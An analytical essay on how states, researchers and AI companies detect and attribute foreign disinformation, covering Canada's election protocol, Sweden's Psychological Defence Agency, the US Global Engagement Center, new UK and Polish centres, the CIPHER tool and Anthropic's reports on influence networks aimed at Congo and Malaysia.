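Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, adopted in 2019, applies during federal election campaigns. By convention, ministers avoid major decisions during this period, and they would have a stake in any announcement about the vote. The protocol therefore leaves the decision whether to make an announcement to five senior civil servants, including the head of the civil service and the prime minister's national security adviser.

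The panel relies on the Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections Task Force, which brings together the electronic intelligence agency, the domestic intelligence service, the federal police and the foreign ministry. Foreign ministry analysts monitor public posts, and the other agencies contribute intelligence that the public can't see.

The panel tells the public about an incident or series of incidents if it threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. Its members weigh how much the incident undermines people's ability to vote freely, how much it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in their information. They have to reach a consensus.

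This threshold depends on the effect of an incident more than on its source. The protocol recognises that officials may not be able to attribute an operation in time, and that foreign actors may work through Canadians. The panel could therefore warn voters about a forged video before polling day without naming a state, and leave any accusation until later.

The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021. During the 2021 campaign, false claims spread on WeChat and in Chinese-language media about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative MP who had proposed a register of foreign agents and who lost his seat in the election. Officials saw the material but couldn't establish whether the Chinese government had directed it.

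Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference, examined the case in her first report, in May 2024. She found strong indications of Chinese involvement and a reasonable possibility that the claims had affected the result in Chiu's district, but she was not certain of either. She also found that foreign interference had not changed which party formed the government.

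Hogue described the threshold for an announcement as very high. Panel members told her inquiry that announcing an incident could do more harm than staying silent, because the announcement itself might influence voters or damage their trust in the election. For example, if the panel had said in 2021 that China was attacking a Conservative candidate, some voters could have suspected the civil service of helping him, and the panel couldn't have withdrawn the statement before polling day if it proved wrong.

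The protocol's weakness was that it had no smaller step for incidents below the threshold for a public announcement. An operation aimed at one of 338 districts could matter enormously to voters there without threatening the national election, and the protocol doesn't specify how much local harm would meet the threshold. Morris Rosenberg, the former civil servant who evaluated the protocol after the 2021 election, had already recommended studying announcements below the threshold.

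Canada used this smaller step during the spring 2025 election campaign. The task force briefed journalists regularly and disclosed two operations, although the panel never found that the threshold had been met. On 7 April the task force described posts about Mark Carney, the Liberal prime minister, from a popular WeChat account that intelligence linked to a body of the Chinese Communist Party. Two weeks later it described online attacks on Joseph Tay, a Conservative candidate and critic of Beijing, including a mock "wanted" poster and attempts to suppress information about him on Chinese-language platforms.

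Both disclosures named a target, a method and a country, so the claim about who was responsible was no weaker despite the lower level of alarm. Evidence used to name China needs the same review whether the panel or the task force publishes it. The posts about Carney included both favourable and unfavourable stories, and an announcement that mentioned only the favourable ones could have suggested that Beijing wanted him to win.

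The briefings gave voters information they would not have had in 2021, and gave the candidates a chance to respond. They also created more occasions for officials to make a public mistake during a campaign. An evaluation after the election can identify such mistakes, but only a second check before each briefing could prevent them.

### Sweden and the United States

Sweden founded its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to identify and counter foreign influence activity aimed at the country, and to help the public resist it. The agency is not allowed to police Swedish opinion or decide whether a Swedish newspaper is right. It does much of its work by explaining and training.

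In early 2022, the agency publicly rebutted posts in several languages that falsely claimed Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Foreign accounts and websites spread the story, but some of the people who shared it were parents in Sweden who had lost custody of their children and felt that the authorities had treated them unjustly. The agency could correctly describe the kidnapping claim as false and its spread as partly foreign, while leaving those parents' complaints to courts and journalists. Software that treated everyone who shared the story as part of the campaign would have wrongly included these parents.

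The US State Department's Global Engagement Center also worked on foreign propaganda. Republicans and several conservative outlets accused it of helping to suppress American speech, partly because it had funded the Global Disinformation Index, which separately rated US news sites as risky for advertisers. The center said its grant had paid for work abroad. Even if the grant paid only for that work, the choice of contractor connected the center to judgements about American publishers. A rule that excludes domestic speakers therefore has to cover contractors' related work, or at least require the agency to disclose it.

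Congress let the center's legal authority expire in December 2024. The State Department moved some of its work to a smaller office for countering foreign information manipulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, saying that the government had used such work to censor Americans. The closure removed one source of wrong accusations, but it also removed the staff's ability to detect real operations. A government that objected only to the domestic effects could have narrowed the office's mandate and published audits instead.

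### New centres in the UK and Poland

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced the National Centre for Information Defence at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He said it would "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states, and gave Russian bots, fake websites and forged newspaper articles as examples. A House of Commons inquiry had recommended such a centre the year before, according to The Wayfinder, a newsletter by the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz.

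Jankowicz, who worked on the US Disinformation Governance Board before its closure in 2022, supports the British plan. She argues that a national centre could coordinate government bodies that now work separately and could inform the public and allies about foreign campaigns. She welcomes Burnham's emphasis on making people less vulnerable to such campaigns instead of removing posts. Nigel Farage called the centre a "Ministry of Truth", and she replies that nobody has produced evidence that it will censor anyone.

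Jankowicz is right that a centre that hasn't started work can't have censored anyone. But the Counter Disinformation Unit also presented itself as a defence against foreign and other harmful falsehoods, and its staff still recorded lawful domestic criticism. That is a good reason to ask for written limits before the new centre opens. Jankowicz herself criticises Burnham for not explaining what "detect, attribute and disrupt" means or what the centre will not do. She also thinks singling out Russia's promotion of far-right narratives was a mistake because it made the project look partisan.

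Big Brother Watch accepts that the government should act against campaigns by hostile states, but wants the centre confined to overseas threats. It also wants Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to oversee the centre, and says that the government has so far kept the committee out of this area despite its requests. The committee would be a suitable auditor because it can examine secret evidence that freedom-of-information requests usually can't obtain, as the group found with the earlier unit.

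The committee's oversight would still come mostly after the event. The government would have to decide separately who approves an attribution and whether the same people choose how to "disrupt" the operation. If one team does all three tasks, an analyst who doubts an attribution may delay colleagues who have already planned the response. The government also has to explain how the centre will divide its work with the National Security Online Information Team, formerly the Counter Disinformation Unit.

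The head of Poland's new centre, Paweł Olszewski, a former deputy minister, has already described two domestic targets as dangers to the state: Grzegorz Braun, a far-right politician, and Kamraty, a pro-Russian movement, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). He may have good evidence. Foreign operations do use domestic politicians, and a rule exempting every politician from scrutiny would be easy to exploit.

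Sympathy with Russia is lawful and doesn't prove that Russia directs the person who holds it. When the head of a detection centre names a politician at the outset, his analysts may feel pressure to find evidence that supports his claim. A safer arrangement would leave suspected crimes by citizens to prosecutors and courts, and limit the centre's public findings to foreign operations and the evidence connecting them to particular accounts.

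France is widening the range of interests it defends. EU DisinfoLab reports that France has created an "information strike force" against disinformation that targets French companies and their reputations abroad. A false story about a product can lead to job losses, but companies also face plenty of accurate criticism, so a company that asks for help shouldn't be the only source for the claim that its critics are wrong.

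### An analyst with an AI tool

Canadian researchers have built CIPHER, a tool that searches for Russian disinformation in English and needs human oversight. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina and Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta led the project, with a team of five engineers. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*, the software maps where Russian narratives are spreading, including over the last 24 hours, and shows how their themes change. The user then investigates and writes the analysis. The team is training CIPHER on Russian-language material and hopes to test it in the Baltic countries.

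There is little public evidence of its accuracy. Marcus Kolga, who runs the Canadian monitoring site DisinfoWatch, said that it was "scarily accurate" and that work that had taken him between half a day and a day now took a few hours. His 20 years' experience gives his opinion some value, but he isn't an independent tester, because he had earlier written a report with McQuinn, who started the project partly to support his work. The newspaper gives no figures for precision or recall.

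Time saved also doesn't measure accuracy. An analyst who finishes in three hours instead of eight because the tool finds the relevant posts may do as good a review as before, but finishing sooner because she accepts the tool's account of where a story came from is a sign of automation bias.

One of Kolga's examples shows why a match with a Russian narrative can mislead. In January 2026 he saw a peak in attacks on the former deputy prime minister Chrystia Freeland, which claimed that her Ukrainian grandfather had collaborated with the Nazis. Her office had denied the accusation, but Canadian newspapers have reported that her grandfather edited a Ukrainian-language newspaper under German control during the war. A historian with no connection to Russia may write about him in similar words. To test CIPHER properly, independent analysts would have to give it both such writing and material from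 real Russian operations, and count how often its users confuse the two.

### Attribution by AI companies

AI companies now make accusations too, because operators use their products to write articles, create fake profiles and build websites. A company can see what a customer asked its model to do, so it has evidence that platforms and governments may not have. If a customer asks a model to plan 1,000 fake accounts, the instructions can reveal coordination that would be hard to prove from the finished posts.

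In September 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, exposed a network of about 70 fake news sites aimed at the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The sites had published at least 318 articles on the conflict in the country's east, its relations with Rwanda and its minerals. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the network to the LKM Company, a French advertising agency whose clients have strong interests in the conflict. Anthropic found no evidence of direct government involvement.

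Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, said his organisation hadn't recognised the full extent of the operation before the AI company disclosed it. Viginum would be unlikely to investigate it, since its mandate covers attacks on France and excludes French actors. Without the disclosure, the network might have continued for much longer.

The finding of no evidence of direct government involvement is properly cautious, but it doesn't rule out that a government was involved. The company sees how a customer uses its models, but may never see the contract or telephone call in which a client orders the campaign. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 40% chance that a government is the client, and that their data would reveal this in 30% of such cases. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to about 32%.

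Anthropic's report also covered an operation aimed at voters in Malaysia, summarised in an AFP story carried by the Danish fact-checker Tjekdet, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026). A foreign actor, whom Anthropic believed to be based in Turkey, used Claude to create about 1,000 fake accounts on X and an artificial news site. The operator sold access to its system and used population and past election data to target voters constituency by constituency. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had gained a foothold among real communities before it ended.

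Here too, the supplier's location doesn't identify the client. A headline could easily turn "based in Turkey" into "Turkey interfered", which would accuse a government because of a contractor's address. In November, Malaysia's communications ministry told parliament that its regulator was seeking more information and an explanation from Anthropic, and would then decide what to do. That at least delays any official response until Malaysian officials have seen more than the published summary.

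If a Malaysian opposition party had bought the service, sharing the records could help expose election cheating, but it might also reveal details of lawful campaigning. A company should therefore have a lawyer and someone who knows the country's politics review what it hands over, and should disclose only what the inquiry needs.

Neither Global Voices nor AFP describes any outside review before Anthropic published its findings. Companies may have careful internal checks, but outsiders have little way to assess them. An AI company also has a commercial interest in showing that it detects misuse, and possibly in not accusing a government that buys its products. Readers can't tell from a published attribution which cases the company decided to leave out.

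The company could reduce this problem without publishing customers' private conversations. Before release, it could have an investigator from outside the original team look for other explanations of the evidence, and give selected records to an independent researcher under a confidentiality agreement. It could also ask any firm it plans to name for a reply, unless the warning would let the operators destroy evidence. The published report should state who did these checks and give their confidence separately for the operator, the client and any state.

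A mistake could have serious consequences in a country where officials already use accusations of falsehood against the press. Police arrested the Congolese journalist Stanis Bujakera in September 2023 for allegedly spreading false information, and a court sentenced him the following March. If an AI company wrongly included a small independent news site in a list of 70 fake ones, the site's journalists could be arrested before the company corrected the list. Each site on such a list therefore needs its own evidence, checked by a person, even if the case against the whole network is overwhelming.
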